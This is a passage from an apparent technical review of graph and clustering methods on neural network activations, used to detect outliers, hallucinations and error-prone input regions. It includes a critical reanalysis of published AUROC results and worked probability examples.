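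Kroeger and Bindschaedler's own test of rarity gave much better results than this would suggest, but it used smaller networks and built the paths differently. They summarised each layer's activation vector with six numbers: its maximum, minimum, mean, variance, skewness and length. They grouped these summaries with a Gaussian mixture, which models the data as overlapping bell-shaped clouds. Each cloud has a minimum likelihood, and an input that falls below it at some layer gets −1 there instead of a cluster number. The detector flags an input if its path occurred too rarely in the training data.

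The experiments used networks trained on three sets of images and tested each detector on seven kinds of outlier, including other image collections and pure noise. The table gives the average AUROC for path rarity, output confidence and two established alternatives. ODIN adjusts the output probabilities to separate familiar from unfamiliar inputs more clearly, and deep k-nearest neighbours compares an input with similar training examples at every layer.

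| Training images | Path rarity | Output confidence | ODIN | Deep k-nearest neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | 0.97 | 0.85 | 0.94 | 0.83 |
| House numbers | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.89 | 0.95 |
| Animals and vehicles | 0.97 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.79 |

With thresholds that accepted 95% of familiar inputs, path rarity missed 6% or 7% of the outliers, while output confidence missed between 21% and 72%.

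This is a large improvement, but the comparison favours path rarity. The team chose the number of clusters using 10,000 pictures from a collection of random images that was also one of the seven outlier sets. Two of the other sets were noise, which real users are unlikely to send by accident.

It's also unclear how much the paths contribute. In the paper's pseudocode, the training images receive their cluster numbers before the algorithm sets any floors. If the lookup table contains only those numbers, a single −1 gives an input a frequency of zero, and the detector flags it regardless of the other layers. The likelihood floors may then account for most of the detector's performance. Testing the floors without the paths would show whether they do. In any case, the six summary numbers don't depend on which neurons were active. The vectors (1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1) have identical summaries, so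 the good scores are little evidence that the visual groups on the hair paths are useful for detection.

### Whether paths change before answers do

Kroeger and Bindschaedler also propose using paths as an early warning of errors. They altered images slightly and measured path agreement, the average share of layers at which an altered image stays in its original cluster. They claim that paths drift before the network starts to make mistakes.

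The experiment with random noise gives this little support. At a noise level of 0.10, path agreement was at least 97% and accuracy at least 99%. At 0.25 they were 90% and 93%. Both had fallen, by similar amounts, so there was no stage at which the paths had clearly changed while the answers were still intact. ("Accuracy" here seems to mean how often the answer stayed the same. It is 100% for unaltered images, although the hair classifier gets only about 86% of its validation images right.)

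Small movements of the picture separated the two measures more.

| Alteration | Path agreement | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Rotation up to 10° | 91.6% | 96.3% |
| Shift up to 5% of the image | 80.6% | 91.1% |
| Both, with scaling up to 10% | 77.4% | 90.4% |

A 5% shift moves these images by about three pixels. With four layers, a path agreement of 77.4% means that at least 23% of the images changed path, and up to 90% could have if each changed at only one layer. Only about 10% of the answers changed, so an alarm that went off at every change of path would go off between two and nine times as often as the answer changed. This sensitivity can help a developer check whether a network copes with shifted images, but in a monitor it would mostly cause false alarms.

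A more basic problem is that a monitor can't measure path agreement in use, because path agreement compares an altered image with its original and the monitor has no original. It could track how the mix of paths changes over a day's traffic, but that would detect distribution shift across the whole batch without identifying which images the model will get wrong.

### From one token to the next

With language models, researchers have mostly used state-transition graphs to detect hallucinations, which are fluent statements that are false or unsupported. *LUNA* (Song, Xie and colleagues, 2023) introduced a general framework for detecting both hallucinations and unusual text. *Polling Hallucinations in Large Language Models via State Transition Dynamics* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) introduced PoLLMgraph, a more specialised detector. The two teams share some members, and their methods have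 the same four steps.

Both methods first make the vectors smaller, because a single token produces 131,072 numbers in a 7-billion-parameter Llama model (32 layers with 4,096 numbers each). They use principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which the vectors vary most and keeps only the coordinates along those directions. PoLLMgraph keeps 1,024 coordinates by default.

Next, each token gets a state, which is the cluster or grid cell that contains its shortened vector. An answer of 20 tokens becomes a sequence of 20 state numbers. Grids over many coordinates consist mostly of empty cells, as do Mapper's boxes when there are many lenses. PoLLMgraph uses 250 states from a Gaussian mixture by default.

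The third step fits a Markov model, which assumes that the next state depends only on the current one. The probability of moving from state $i$ to state $j$ is the number of observed moves from $i$ to $j$ divided by the total number of observed moves out of $i$.

The last step attaches labels. PoLLMgraph fits separate probabilities for true and false answers. If $o_1, \dots, o_n$ are the states and $y$ is the label, then

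$$\Pr(o_{1:n}, y) = \Pr(y)\,\Pr(o_1 \mid y)\prod_{t=2}^{n}\Pr(o_t \mid o_{t-1}, y).$$

The detector computes this value for both labels, then divides the value for "false" by the sum of the two values to get the probability that an answer is false.

Suppose there are only two states, A and B, and every answer starts in A. True and false answers leave A in the same way, but false answers tend to get stuck in B.

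| Move | True answers | False answers |
|---|---|---|
| A to A | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| A to B | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| B to A | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| B to B | 0.4 | 0.9 |

A new answer follows the sequence A, A, B, B. Its probability is 0.7 × 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.084 if answers of this kind are true and 0.7 × 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.189 if they are false. When true and false answers are equally common, the chance that this one is false is 0.189 / 0.273, or 69%. For the sequence A, B, A, B, the two probabilities are 0.054 and 0.009, so the chance that the answer is false is 14%. Both answers visit each state twice and differ only in the edges they follow, so a method that only counted visits would score them the same.

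PoLLMgraph also has a version with a hidden Markov model, which adds a second set of unobserved states. Each hidden state produces the observed clusters with probabilities learned from the sequences, so several clusters can count as one underlying condition. The default is 100 hidden states.

### How well the token graphs detect false answers

Zhu and colleagues tested PoLLMgraph on TruthfulQA, a set of about 800 questions that can lead models to repeat popular falsehoods, and on HaluEval, a larger set of questions with true and invented answers. They used four 13-billion-parameter models from the Llama family. The last column of the table covers two of these models, with detectors fitted on HaluEval and tested on TruthfulQA. All figures are AUROC.

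| Detector | TruthfulQA | HaluEval | Fitted on HaluEval, tested on TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden Markov | 0.83–0.88 | 0.71–0.75 | 0.74–0.77 |
| Plain Markov | 0.64–0.73 | 0.62–0.69 | 0.64–0.72 |
| Other detectors that use activations | 0.59–0.67 | 0.55–0.65 | 0.57–0.63 |
| Output uncertainty | 0.52–0.54 | 0.55–0.58 | |

Output uncertainty is hardly better than chance here. TruthfulQA is a hard test for it because a model trained on many copies of a popular myth tends to repeat it confidently. The activations evidently contain information about these errors that the uncertainty score lacks.

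The hidden Markov versions do best, and it is tempting to credit the transitions. But Zhu and colleagues simplify the model when they use it to predict. They assume that each hidden state depends only on the label and not on the state before it. Under that assumption, the formula reduces to

$$\Pr(y \mid o_{1:n}) \propto \Pr(y)\prod_{t=1}^{n}\sum_{s}\Pr(s \mid y)\,\Pr(o_t \mid s),$$

where $s$ runs over the hidden states. This is a product with one factor per token, and a product is the same in any order. The sequences A, A, B, B and A, B, A, B would get identical scores. Token order has an influence only earlier, when the algorithm learns the hidden states. If the team's code follows the formula, the most successful detector in the table ignores the edges when it judges an answer, and the one that uses them is the plain Markov version at 0.64 to 0.73.

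A shortage of data may explain why the plain version is weaker. With 250 states, each label has 62,500 possible moves. In one experiment by Zhu and colleagues, PoLLMgraph already worked well with 82 labelled answers, but 82 answers of 20 tokens contain fewer than 1,600 moves. The simplified hidden model needs only 100 probabilities per label and can learn the rest from unlabelled answers.

Part of the hidden Markov model's lead seems to be specific to its training data. With clusters from a Gaussian mixture, it beat the plain Markov model by 0.12 to 0.15 on Alpaca and Llama 2 when both were trained on TruthfulQA. When both were trained on HaluEval, the lead on TruthfulQA was 0.03. With grid cells, the same change in training data reduced the lead from about 0.18 to about 0.11. Training the hidden Markov model on some TruthfulQA categories and testing it on others gave an AUROC of around 0.7.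 A monitor will receive questions unlike its labelled examples, so 0.7 to 0.77 is a more realistic expectation than 0.88.

Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned a version of GPT-3 to label answers as true or false, and used its labels both to fit the detectors and to evaluate them. If a detector reproduced a consistent error in these labels, the evaluation would count it as correct. The detector also made some obvious mistakes of its own. It failed to flag the statement that Barack Obama was born in Kenya, and it flagged correct answers about watermelon seeds and Napoleon's height, perhaps because the wording was unusual.

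LUNA comes closest to a second test of the idea. Song and colleagues tried up to 180 combinations of settings on each task, with models of 7 and 13 billion parameters. For hallucinations, they give each state the average truthfulness of the labelled answers that passed through it, and score a new answer by averaging the values of the states it visits. When a model answered that water vapour is denser than air, the value dropped to 0.01 near the word "denser". This score doesn't use the edges. For unusual and adversarial text, the score is the average transition probability, which depends only on the edges.

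| Task | Model | Mean AUROC | Best AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| False answers, TruthfulQA | Alpaca-7B | 0.67 | 0.71 |
| False answers, TruthfulQA | Llama2-7B | 0.64 | 0.69 |
| Wrong programs, HumanEval | CodeLlama-13B | 0.69 | 0.90 |
| Wrong programs, MBPP | CodeLlama-13B | 0.67 | 0.73 |
| Reviews rewritten in another style | Alpaca-7B | 0.55 | 0.65 |
| Reviews rewritten in another style | Llama2-7B | 0.63 | 0.85 |
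| Adversarial text | Alpaca-7B | 0.59 | 0.83 |
| Adversarial text | Llama2-7B | 0.62 | 0.80 |

The rewritten reviews are film reviews in styles such as Shakespearean English, and the models' transitions on them were often no less typical than on the originals. The best scores are high, but each comes from the best of many settings, chosen after the scores were known. The means are also inflated because they include only settings in which normal and abnormal texts had significantly different transition probabilities, which was 20% of the settings for TruthfulQA on Alpaca. The best predictor of a good setting was how precisely the states' values matched the true labels, so choosing a setting well requires labels from the same task.

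On TruthfulQA, LUNA's scores are close to those of PoLLMgraph's plain Markov version, but they don't reproduce the advantage of hidden Markov models. In LUNA, the top five settings on every task were plain Markov chains, and Song and colleagues suspect that a second layer of states loses too much detail. The two methods also attach labels differently, which may explain some of the disagreement. Both papers therefore support a score of around 0.7, while the range of 0.83 to 0.88 comes from only one method on one set of questions.

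### What later work has added

The clearest evidence that edges help comes from *ReGA* (Wei, Wu and Sun, 2025), which detects harmful requests. *ReGA* argues that LUNA needs too many states, from hundreds to millions, because it tries to model everything in the activations. It instead compares safe and harmful prompts, keeps the eight directions along which the middle layer's vectors vary most, and clusters the reduced vectors into 32 states. It scores each state by the share of its inputs that are safe, and each transition by its probability in safe text. On six older 7-billion-parameter models, the average AUROC was 0.920 with states alone, 0.865 with transitions alone and 0.975 with both.

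The two scores can overlap, as one of their examples shows. A prompt asks for a script to exploit software vulnerabilities, and the model moves from a state where 92% of examples are safe to one where 12% are. That move has a probability of 0.01 in safe text. Both scores fall at the same moment because safe text seldom enters a state full of harmful examples. Some of the gain from adding transitions could come just from combining two noisy estimates of the same thing. Shuffling the order of the states, as Babus and Nasrin scrambled the edges of their Mapper graphs, would show how much of the gain depends on sequence.

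The prompts were also fairly easy to separate, because the safe ones all came from one collection and the harmful ones all came from another. At the more accurate of its two suggested thresholds, the detector caught an average of 81% of requests across models on HarmBench, a different set of harmful requests, but only 43% for the weakest model.

Much of the other recent work applies these graphs to chains of thought, the intermediate reasoning that a model writes before its answer. In *Topology of Reasoning*, Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2025) average the activation vectors over each line of reasoning, group the lines into 200 clusters and draw an edge from each line's cluster to the next line's cluster. Some clusters have an obvious meaning, such as multiplication, addition, or lines where the model writes "wait" and checks its work. Reasoning models produced graphs with more loops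 (about five per problem) and a larger spread than the ordinary models they were built from.

Longer outputs could explain much of this difference. A random walk over 200 clusters returns to an earlier one about 60% of the time within 20 steps, and almost always within 60, so a model that writes more will loop more even if its reasoning has no special structure. Loops also aren't a reliable sign of better reasoning. Every graph from the 14-billion-parameter model had a loop, a larger share than for the more accurate 32-billion-parameter model, and Minegishi and colleagues attribute some of the smaller model's loops to its tendency to switch between languages. The graphs show average differences between models but don't identify which answers are wrong.

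Several papers confirm that the transitions have some order. *Explainable Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) fits a Markov chain to clustered reasoning steps from Llama, Gemma and Qwen models. Some clusters appear mostly at the start of the reasoning and others mostly at the end, as one would expect of any text that sets up a problem and then concludes. *Towards Interpretable and Inference-Optimal COT Reasoning with Sparse Autoencoder-Guided Generation* (2025) clusters tokens by their sparse-autoencoder features and counts the transitions between clusters in mathematical text. *How Hard Does It Think?* (2026) also uses k-means to turn reasoning steps into a sequence of states. The basic method is still in use, though more often to study reasoning than to catch hallucinations.

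Newer hallucination detectors tend to follow the activations without clustering them. *ICR Probe* (2025) measures how much each part of a layer contributes to the change in a token's vector, and combines these measurements across all layers. *LLM Hallucination Detection* (2025) treats the activations as a signal over time and looks for abnormal frequencies. *HalluSAE* (2026) looks for the point where a generated answer shifts from a stable course into a lasting error. Such errors resemble the false answers that get stuck in state B.

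Other detectors learn from raw activations. ffabffrasca's *Detecting LLM Misbehaviors from the Inside Out* describes ACT-ViT, which arranges a model's activations by layer and token and processes them like an image, so it can use changes across both layers and tokens. On three language models, it outperformed probes, which are simple classifiers that use the vector of a single token at a single layer. It also worked on a language model it hadn't seen in training, after the team fitted one small adapter. The same team's CHARM, from *Neural Message-Passing on Attention Graphs for Hallucination Detection* (2025), uses a graph whose nodes are the tokens of a single answer and whose edges show which tokens the model attended to. It beat earlier detectors based on activations or attention. These comparisons don't show how much worse a cluster graph would do than either method on the same questions,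 but they suggest that clustering is optional. Its remaining advantage is that a person can inspect a few dozen states but not a large array of activations.

*Emergent Slow Thinking in LLMs as Inverse Tree Freezing* (2025) also describes a "node-stability problem", in which the cluster graph changes with the layer, the length of the reasoning segments, the clustering algorithm and the training checkpoint. Detectors that don't use clusters depend on the model too. *LLM Hallucination Detection via Low-rank Multilinear Decomposition* (2026) points out that activations are specific to each model, and that a detector with many inputs and few labels can easily overfit. It therefore compresses the activations without using labels and saves the labels for a small classifier at the end. A monitor built on a state-transition graph could also get by with few labels, because counting transitions needs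 none. But after each update to the model, someone would still have to rebuild the clusters and check again which ones are associated with errors.

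## Error-prone regions

Mapper graphs, nearest-neighbour graphs and state-transition graphs sort inputs into groups, and some groups contain far more errors than others. A group with many errors may reflect a real weakness in the model, which an engineer can fix or a monitor can watch for, or it may result from a few bad labels or chance.

### Error rate and coverage

Singla, Nushi and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding Failures of Deep Networks via Robust Feature Extraction*, describe a group of inputs $C$ with two numbers:

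$$\mathrm{ER}(C) = \frac{\text{errors in } C}{\text{inputs in } C}, \qquad \mathrm{EC}(C) = \frac{\text{errors in } C}{\text{errors in the whole test set}}.$$

ER is the group's error rate. EC, its error coverage, is the share of all the model's errors that fall inside the group. The base error rate is the error rate on the whole test set.

Suppose a model makes 100 errors on 1,000 inputs, a base error rate of 10%. If a cluster of 50 inputs contains 30 of the errors, its error rate is 60% and its coverage, the share of all errors it contains, is 30%. Either number can be high while the other is low. A single misclassified input has an error rate of 100% but a coverage of 1%, and the whole test set has a coverage of 100% but only the base error rate. Singla and colleagues therefore rank groups by the product of the two, which is 0.18 for the cluster, 0.10 for the whole set and 0.01 for the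 single input.

In one of their real examples, a standard image network misclassified 31% of ImageNet's purses. Among the images where a feature that seemed to detect buckles was weak, the error rate was 42%, and these images accounted for 64% of the errors. By those figures, this group contains about 47% of all the purse images. An engineer could use this finding to collect more pictures of purses without buckles. But a weak buckle feature would be a poor alarm for errors, because it would flag almost half of all purses, and the network classifies 58% of those correctly.

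### Hard inputs, bad labels and luck

Some errors are isolated hard cases. D'Eon and colleagues listed the ImageNet photographs with the highest loss (a number that grows as the model gives less probability to the correct answer). One of them, labeled "pizza", showed a squirrel in a tree holding a piece of pizza. We can learn little from an error on this picture about how the network handles other pictures of squirrels or pizza.

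Bad labels are harder to recognise, because they can affect a whole group of similar inputs. The seven cars that Liu and colleagues found with GTDA were all labelled "cassette player". *The mind's eye of a neural network system*, a Purdue University news release, says the pictures came from online sales listings that mentioned the cars' stereos, though the research paper offers this only as a conjecture. The release presents the case as a network mistaking cars for cassette players, but the network was trained on these labels and its predictions usually matched them, so the group's measured error rate was only 19%. None of the data set's ten classes is for cars, so no prediction could actually have been right.

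Labels can also be bad because the categories overlap. On the Amazon product network, Liu and colleagues traced a model's confusion between routers and networking products to items such as modems and wireless access points, which could reasonably belong to either category. A more advanced model made the same errors. The region is genuine in that it will persist on new data, but removing it requires redefining the categories rather than improving the model.

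*Visualizing Deep Neural Networks with Topographic Activation Maps* (2022) changed the label of 90% of the handwritten zeros in a training set to "1" and trained a small network on the result. Wrongly and correctly classified digits of the same group then had very similar activations. If a cluster's errors and correct answers have very similar activations, the training labels are worth checking first, although the similarity can have other causes.

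Luck is the easiest of these problems to calculate. Suppose that errors fall completely at random, at a base rate of 10%. The chance that a cluster of five inputs contains three or more errors is

$$10 \times 0.1^3 \times 0.9^2 + 5 \times 0.1^4 \times 0.9 + 0.1^5 \approx 0.0086.$$

Among 1,000 such clusters, about nine will by chance have an error rate of at least 60%, the rate in the cluster of 50 above. With clusters of 20, chance would produce a rate that high only about once in 17 million clusters. An analyst who colours the nodes of a graph by error rate should therefore look at their size as well. Methods that use the errors to draw the groups need even more caution, because in effect they search through far more than 1,000 candidates. The analyst can correct for this by setting a group's boundary first and then measuring its error rate on inputs that were not used to draw it.

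### Why weak spots should show up in activations

The case for looking for error-prone regions among activation vectors depends on four claims, and each of them can fail.

1. **Similar inputs have similar activations.** d'Eon and colleagues call this an emergent property of deep learning, and they don't know how much it depends on the architecture or the training method. The trouble is that the network's idea of similarity may leave out exactly what matters. Suppose a network that should distinguish waterbirds from landbirds has only learned to distinguish water from land. It sees 90 landbirds and 10 waterbirds, all photographed on land, and gets all 10 waterbirds wrong. Their vectors lie among those of the landbirds, so the cluster has an error rate of 10% and nobody notices it. d'Eon and colleagues expect their own method to struggle with such networks.
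2. **Errors concentrate in some places.** They may all concentrate in the same place, such as the border between two classes, where output confidence is low anyway. A map that shows one large patch of errors doesn't distinguish between kinds of failure.
3. **The concentration persists in fresh data.** If an analyst picks the worst of many clusters, some of its errors will usually be luck, and its error rate will fall when new inputs arrive. Fresh data from the same source are also an easy test, since a model in use may receive inputs from elsewhere.
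4. **A person can name what the group shares.** People are good at finding something in common among 20 pictures. The name they choose may also fit thousands of pictures that the model handles perfectly well.

In a small study, *Understanding Deep Neural Networks Using Topological Data Analysis*, Goldfarb (2018) built Mapper graphs from the activations of VGG16, an image network, on 5,000 photographs of cats and dogs. One low-accuracy group included several caged cougars and panthers that the network had labelled as chimpanzees and other apes. Goldfarb suspected that the training set had many pictures of chimpanzees in zoos. A heat map of one caged cougar supported this, because the strongest activations fell on the cage rather than the animal. But the misclassified images in the activation graph formed a single dense area, so the graph did not separate errors by cause.

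Goldfarb did find four separate groups in another graph, which used the pixels of 2,000 images instead of activations. The groups contained cluttered backgrounds, glare, chameleons mistaken for green lizards, and images with shadows or little colour. The graph marked images whose label was "problematic", meaning that it appeared at least three times and the network was right less than 40% of the time. The groups are weaker evidence than they seem, because many of these labels may have met that definition by chance. The 2,000 images were spread over most of ImageNet's 1,000 labels, so there were few images per label. VGG16 is right about 70% of the time overall, so a label of average difficulty that appears exactly three times has a 21% chance of getting at most one correct answer.

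### Fibres of Failure

In *Fibres of Failure*, Carlsson, Carlsson and Vejdemo-Johansson (2018) used failure groups to correct a network's answers. They trained a network on 60,000 handwritten digits, and it classified 99.05% of 10,000 test digits correctly. Its accuracy fell to 40.45% on noisy copies of the test digits, each made by flipping 25% of the pixels at random.

The 20,000 clean and noisy images went into a Mapper graph. The distance between two images depended on 9,472 activations from three layers near the end of the network, with the ten output probabilities left out. There were four lenses:

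- the direction along which the data vary most (the first principal component);
- the probability of the digit that the network chose;
- the probability of the correct digit;
- the correct digit itself.

An algorithm then searched the graph for tightly connected parts in which the probability of the correct digit was roughly constant. Carlsson and colleagues classed each part with at least 15 images and an accuracy below 99.05% as a failure group. They repeated this on five overlapping training sets of 16,000 images, called folds, and found between 37 and 41 failure groups in each. The groups in a fold together contained 4,937 images on average, of which only about ten were clean.

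Three of the groups consisted of noisy fives that the network mostly misclassified as eights. In one group, the network still gave some probability to 5. In the other two it gave almost none, and in one of those it also often predicted 2 or 3. To find out why, the team compared each group with correctly classified fives and picked out the neurons whose activations differed most. Some of these neurons appeared to detect fives and were often inactive in the failure groups. Others appeared to detect eights and activated where noise had closed a loop in a written five. This explanation is convincing and more useful than knowing that noisy digits are hard to classify.

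To correct these errors, the team trained a simple classifier to recognise members of each failure group from their activations. When a new image resembled a group, the correction layer replaced the network's answer with the group's correct digit. This raised accuracy on 10,000 newly corrupted images from 41.14% to 60.47% and almost never interfered with clean images.

There are two reasons to discount this result. First, the lenses include the correct digit and its probability, so Mapper necessarily groups images with similar errors, as Carlsson and colleagues acknowledge. High-error groups will therefore appear whenever the network makes errors, even if the activations have no structure. Only the division of images with the same digit and similar errors, such as the three groups of fives, depends on the activations. Second, the cut-off for a failure group is very lenient. A group of 100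 images with a single error qualifies, although the network's base error rate on the mixed data was about 31%.

The new test images were made by adding new noise to the same 10,000 digits, so the classifiers had already seen noisy versions of most of the same handwriting. The five folds are a fairer test, since the test part contained the only noisy copy of each of its noisy digits. The correction raised accuracy there from 69.40% to 75.83%. About half of those images were clean, and the correction hardly affected them, so the gain on the noisy half was about 13 percentage points. The gain on the new noise was 19 points, and familiar handwriting may account for about a third of it.

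The most important omission is a comparison with retraining. Carlsson and colleagues had thousands of noisy images with correct labels, and the obvious use for them is to train the network on them, but they don't report how well that works. They also don't report results for a simpler classifier that predicts the digit directly from the same activations, which would show whether the 40 or so groups help at all. The experiment shows that activations contain usable information about the correct answer when the output is wrong, but not that a graph is needed to extract it.

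The team also applied the method, without adding artificial noise, to a model that predicts temperatures in electric steel furnaces. In some failure groups, the predictions were consistently too high or too low by close to 100°C, and the groups were associated with particular material compositions. This is closer to what a monitor needs, but the paper gives no accuracy figures for it.

### Searching for regions directly

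Much of the later work searches for error-prone regions without first building a map. Researchers call this slice discovery. A slice is a group of inputs that share some attribute.

Spotlight, the method that d'Eon and colleagues used to find the Spanish reviews, places a soft-edged ball in activation space. An input with activation vector $x$ gets the weight

$$k = \max\left(1 - \tau\lVert x - \mu\rVert^2,\; 0\right),$$

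where $\mu$ is the centre of the ball and $\tau$ controls its size. The weight is 1 at the centre and falls to 0 at the edge. The algorithm moves and resizes the ball to make the weighted average loss as high as possible. Without a further condition it would shrink to the single worst input, so the total weight must reach a minimum, which was 2% of the data for images and 5% for other data. To find another region, the algorithm reduces the losses it has already covered and starts again.

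On a network that predicted gender from photos of faces, five spotlights picked out faces in profile, young children, faces in shadow, Black faces in poor light, and Asian faces. The method had no labels for age, race or lighting. It was less successful on chest X-rays, where the two failures the team could name (images with the letter "R" at the side, and images with very high contrast) were just as easy to find in a list of the worst errors.

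*Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) takes its vectors from a separate model that places pictures and descriptions in one space. It fits a Gaussian mixture to the vectors, the predictions and the correct labels together, so that each cluster tends to contain inputs of one kind with one kind of error. The shared space also lets Domino suggest a description for each cluster. PlaneSpot, a related method, reduces each vector to two coordinates, adds the model's confidence as a third and fits a similar mixture.

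To compare such methods, Eyuboglu and colleagues created 1,235 test cases, each with a known weak group. In some cases, the group was rare in the training data. In others, the model could rely on a misleading correlation, or many members of the group had wrong labels. Domino identified the group in 36% of cases, compared with at most 23% for earlier methods.

Yu, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness*, bring the graph back. Their method, MCSD, joins each input to its ten nearest neighbours and sets $q_{ij} = 1$ if input $j$ is among the nearest neighbours of input $i$, and 0 otherwise. The compactness of a group $S$ is

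$$\mathrm{MC}(S) = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{i,j \in S} q_{ij}.$$

A group's compactness is the average number of a member's ten nearest neighbours that are also in the group. If four inputs in a group of five each have two such neighbours and the fifth has none, the compactness is 8/5, or 1.6. The highest possible value is 10.

MCSD looks for a group that has both high losses and high compactness. It gives every input a weight $w_i$ between 0 and 1 and solves

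$$\max_{w}\; \sum_i w_i \ell_i + \lambda \sum_{i,j} w_i w_j q_{ij} \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_i w_i \le \alpha n.$$

Here $\ell_i$ is the loss on input $i$, $n$ is the number of inputs, $\alpha$ limits the group to a small share of them, and $\lambda$ sets the importance of compactness. The inputs with the highest weights form the group. The edges can easily outweigh the losses. With $\lambda = 1$, a correctly classified input with a loss of 0.1 and eight edges to the group adds 8.1 to the total, while an isolated error with a loss of 4 adds 4. This is deliberate, since an isolated error isn't part of a region, but as a result MCSD can fill a group with inputs that the model gets right.

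The table shows results on dcbench, a public set of 886 test cases of the kind Eyuboglu and colleagues designed. The score is precision at 10, the percentage of a method's ten top-ranked inputs that belong to the planted group.

| Why the group is weak | Spotlight | PlaneSpot | Domino | MCSD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading correlation | 32.3 | 26.1 | 36.2 | 47.4 |
| Rare in training | 28.7 | 18.1 | 52.5 | 61.1 |
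| Wrong labels | 43.2 | 29.4 | 51.7 | 60.6 |

MCSD's lead of 9 to 11 points over Domino in precision at 10 is good evidence for the graph, because precision is measured against groups that somebody else defined. Its higher compactness scores are not good evidence, because MCSD maximises compactness. Precision at 10 also covers only the inputs a method ranks highest. Average precision, which covers the whole ranking, was between 38% and 52%, so MCSD often recovers part of a group and mixes in other inputs.

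Yu and colleagues also tested the effect of the edges directly by varying $\lambda$ on a classifier that recognises blond hair. With $\lambda = 0$, where the edges have no influence, the group had an error rate of 72% and a compactness of 2.9. With $\lambda = 0.8$, the error rate rose to 82% and compactness only to 3.7. At $\lambda = 2$, the team's choice, the error rate was 66% and compactness 8.1. Giving neighbours a little weight seems to help the errors carry over to other images, perhaps because it excludes isolated chance errors. Giving them more weight produces a group that is easier to interpret but has a lower error rate. This is one category in one data set, but the result is more favourable to edges than the one Babus and Nasrin obtained with their motion-sensor graphs.

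### Whose activations to use

MCSD builds its graph from the vectors of CLIP, a separate model trained on pictures and captions, rather than from the inspected model's activations. The inspected model contributes only its losses. Domino also relies on a separate model, and Singla and colleagues take their features from a network trained to resist small alterations to images. They note that such features may describe the data without being part of what the inspected model computes.

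An outside model has a clear advantage for finding error-prone regions. In the bird example, the failing network put the 10 waterbirds among 90 landbirds, and the cluster's error rate was 10%. An outside model that can recognise a waterbird would put the 10 in their own cluster, with an error rate of 100%. Eyuboglu and colleagues report that vectors informed by text can make the groups more coherent, which also makes them easier to name.

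The choice of outside model may not matter much. When Yu and colleagues replaced their version of CLIP with another version or with an ordinary image network trained on ImageNet, the group's error rate stayed between 66% and 71%, and its compactness between 7.2 and 8.8. They didn't test the inspected classifier's own activations, which is the comparison that matters most here.

An outside model can miss error-prone regions too. If a classifier fails because of a faint pixel pattern that CLIP ignores, the failures will be scattered all over CLIP's map but might form a tight cluster in the classifier's own activations. The Spanish reviews are a milder example of a failure that a model's own activations reveal. An outside model is probably the better starting point for finding what kinds of input go wrong, while the inspected model's own activations are better for finding what it confuses. Where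 the two maps disagree, the inspected model may be ignoring a difference that matters.

### Whether people name the right group

An engineer needs a description of the region to collect more data of the right kind. In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) tested whether people can provide one. They trained a network to detect objects in everyday photographs and looked at five kinds of object, including giraffes, trains and broccoli. Domino and PlaneSpot each produced 20 groups of images in which the network tended to miss the object. For comparison, they also made 20 groups of randomly chosen misses.

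Fifteen computer-science students each saw 12 groups of 20 pictures and described where they thought the network did badly. The team then searched for pictures that fitted each description and found enough to check 136 of the 180 descriptions. A description counted as correct if the network's accuracy on those pictures was at least 20 percentage points lower than its accuracy on that kind of object in general.

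| Source of the pictures | Correct descriptions | Pictures that fitted the description |
|---|---|---|
| Random misses | 35% | 8.8 of 20 |
| PlaneSpot | 49% | 12.8 of 20 |
| Domino | 73% | 12.9 of 20 |

Only the difference between Domino and random misses was statistically significant. More worryingly, the last column shows that pictures from PlaneSpot fitted their descriptions just as well as pictures from Domino, but PlaneSpot's descriptions were correct much less often. Across both methods, there was almost no correlation between how many pictures fitted a description and whether it was correct. When at least 15 of the 20 pictures fitted, 60% of descriptions were correct, compared with 61% overall.

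Johnson and colleagues suspect that the methods choose a misleading sample. Suppose a detector misses 20 of 100 giraffes behind fences, which is no worse than its miss rate on other giraffes. An algorithm that looks for similar errors may return only those 20. Every picture then shows both a fence and an error, so a user will naturally conclude that the detector fails on giraffes behind fences, although it finds 80% of them. Coherence is therefore a poor substitute for testing, and so is compactness in MCSD.

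People also disagreed about what the groups had in common. Three students described each group from Domino and PlaneSpot. All three descriptions were equivalent for only 25% of the groups, and all three were different for 30%. The study was small, and none of the students worked with the model professionally, but it's the best evidence here on whether people can name what a group shares. With a good method they can do so fairly often, though they can't tell when they are wrong.

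Several students wanted to see pictures outside the group to check their ideas. A graph could provide these because its edges connect a group of errors to similar inputs that the model handles correctly. In the giraffe example, the 80 successes would probably be close neighbours of the 20 failures. Johnson and colleagues showed fixed grids of pictures, so we can't tell from their study whether edges would have improved the descriptions.

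Researchers can also test a description by adding examples that fit it to the training data and retraining the model. In the hair-colour classifier, the pictures of blond people that MCSD selected were nearly all of men, a group on which classifiers trained on that data set are known to do poorly. Yu and colleagues added pictures of blond men to the training data, along with a second group that MCSD had found, and retrained the model. Accuracy on the worst group rose from 37.8% to 59.8%, while adding the same number of random pictures raised it to only 42.4%. On chest X-rays, where the groups differed in the angle of the image, accuracy on the worst group rose from 40.3% to 70.1%, compared with 50.0% for random additions. These results show that correctly describing a region can make retraining much more effective. *Fibres of Failure* does not include such a comparison.

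### Text and made-up answers

The results on text are more mixed. MCSD worked well on a toxic-comment classifier, where it found a group of toxic comments with 25% accuracy, compared with 61% for toxic comments in general. Most comments in the group expressed positive attitudes towards minority groups while insulting someone else, and the classifier seemed to treat the positive attitude as a sign that a comment was harmless. Spotlight did less well on a question-answering model. It picked out questions about packet switching and civil disobedience, the two topics with the highest loss, but d'Eon and colleagues found little structure beyond that. They also weren't sure which token's vector to use.

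Mao, Kaushik and colleagues (2026), in *Visualizing and Benchmarking LLM Factual Hallucination Tendencies via Internal State Analysis*, looked for clusters of hallucinated answers in a language model's activations. They gave models false claims, with or without an invented citation, and GPT-4.1 judged whether each response contained a hallucination. They reduced the activation vectors to 100 coordinates and grouped them with k-means, choosing the number of clusters that brought each cluster's hallucination rate as close as possible to 0% or 100%. Although this choice favored separating hallucinations from other responses, they saw no obvious pattern, and two clusters had slightly higher rates than the rest.

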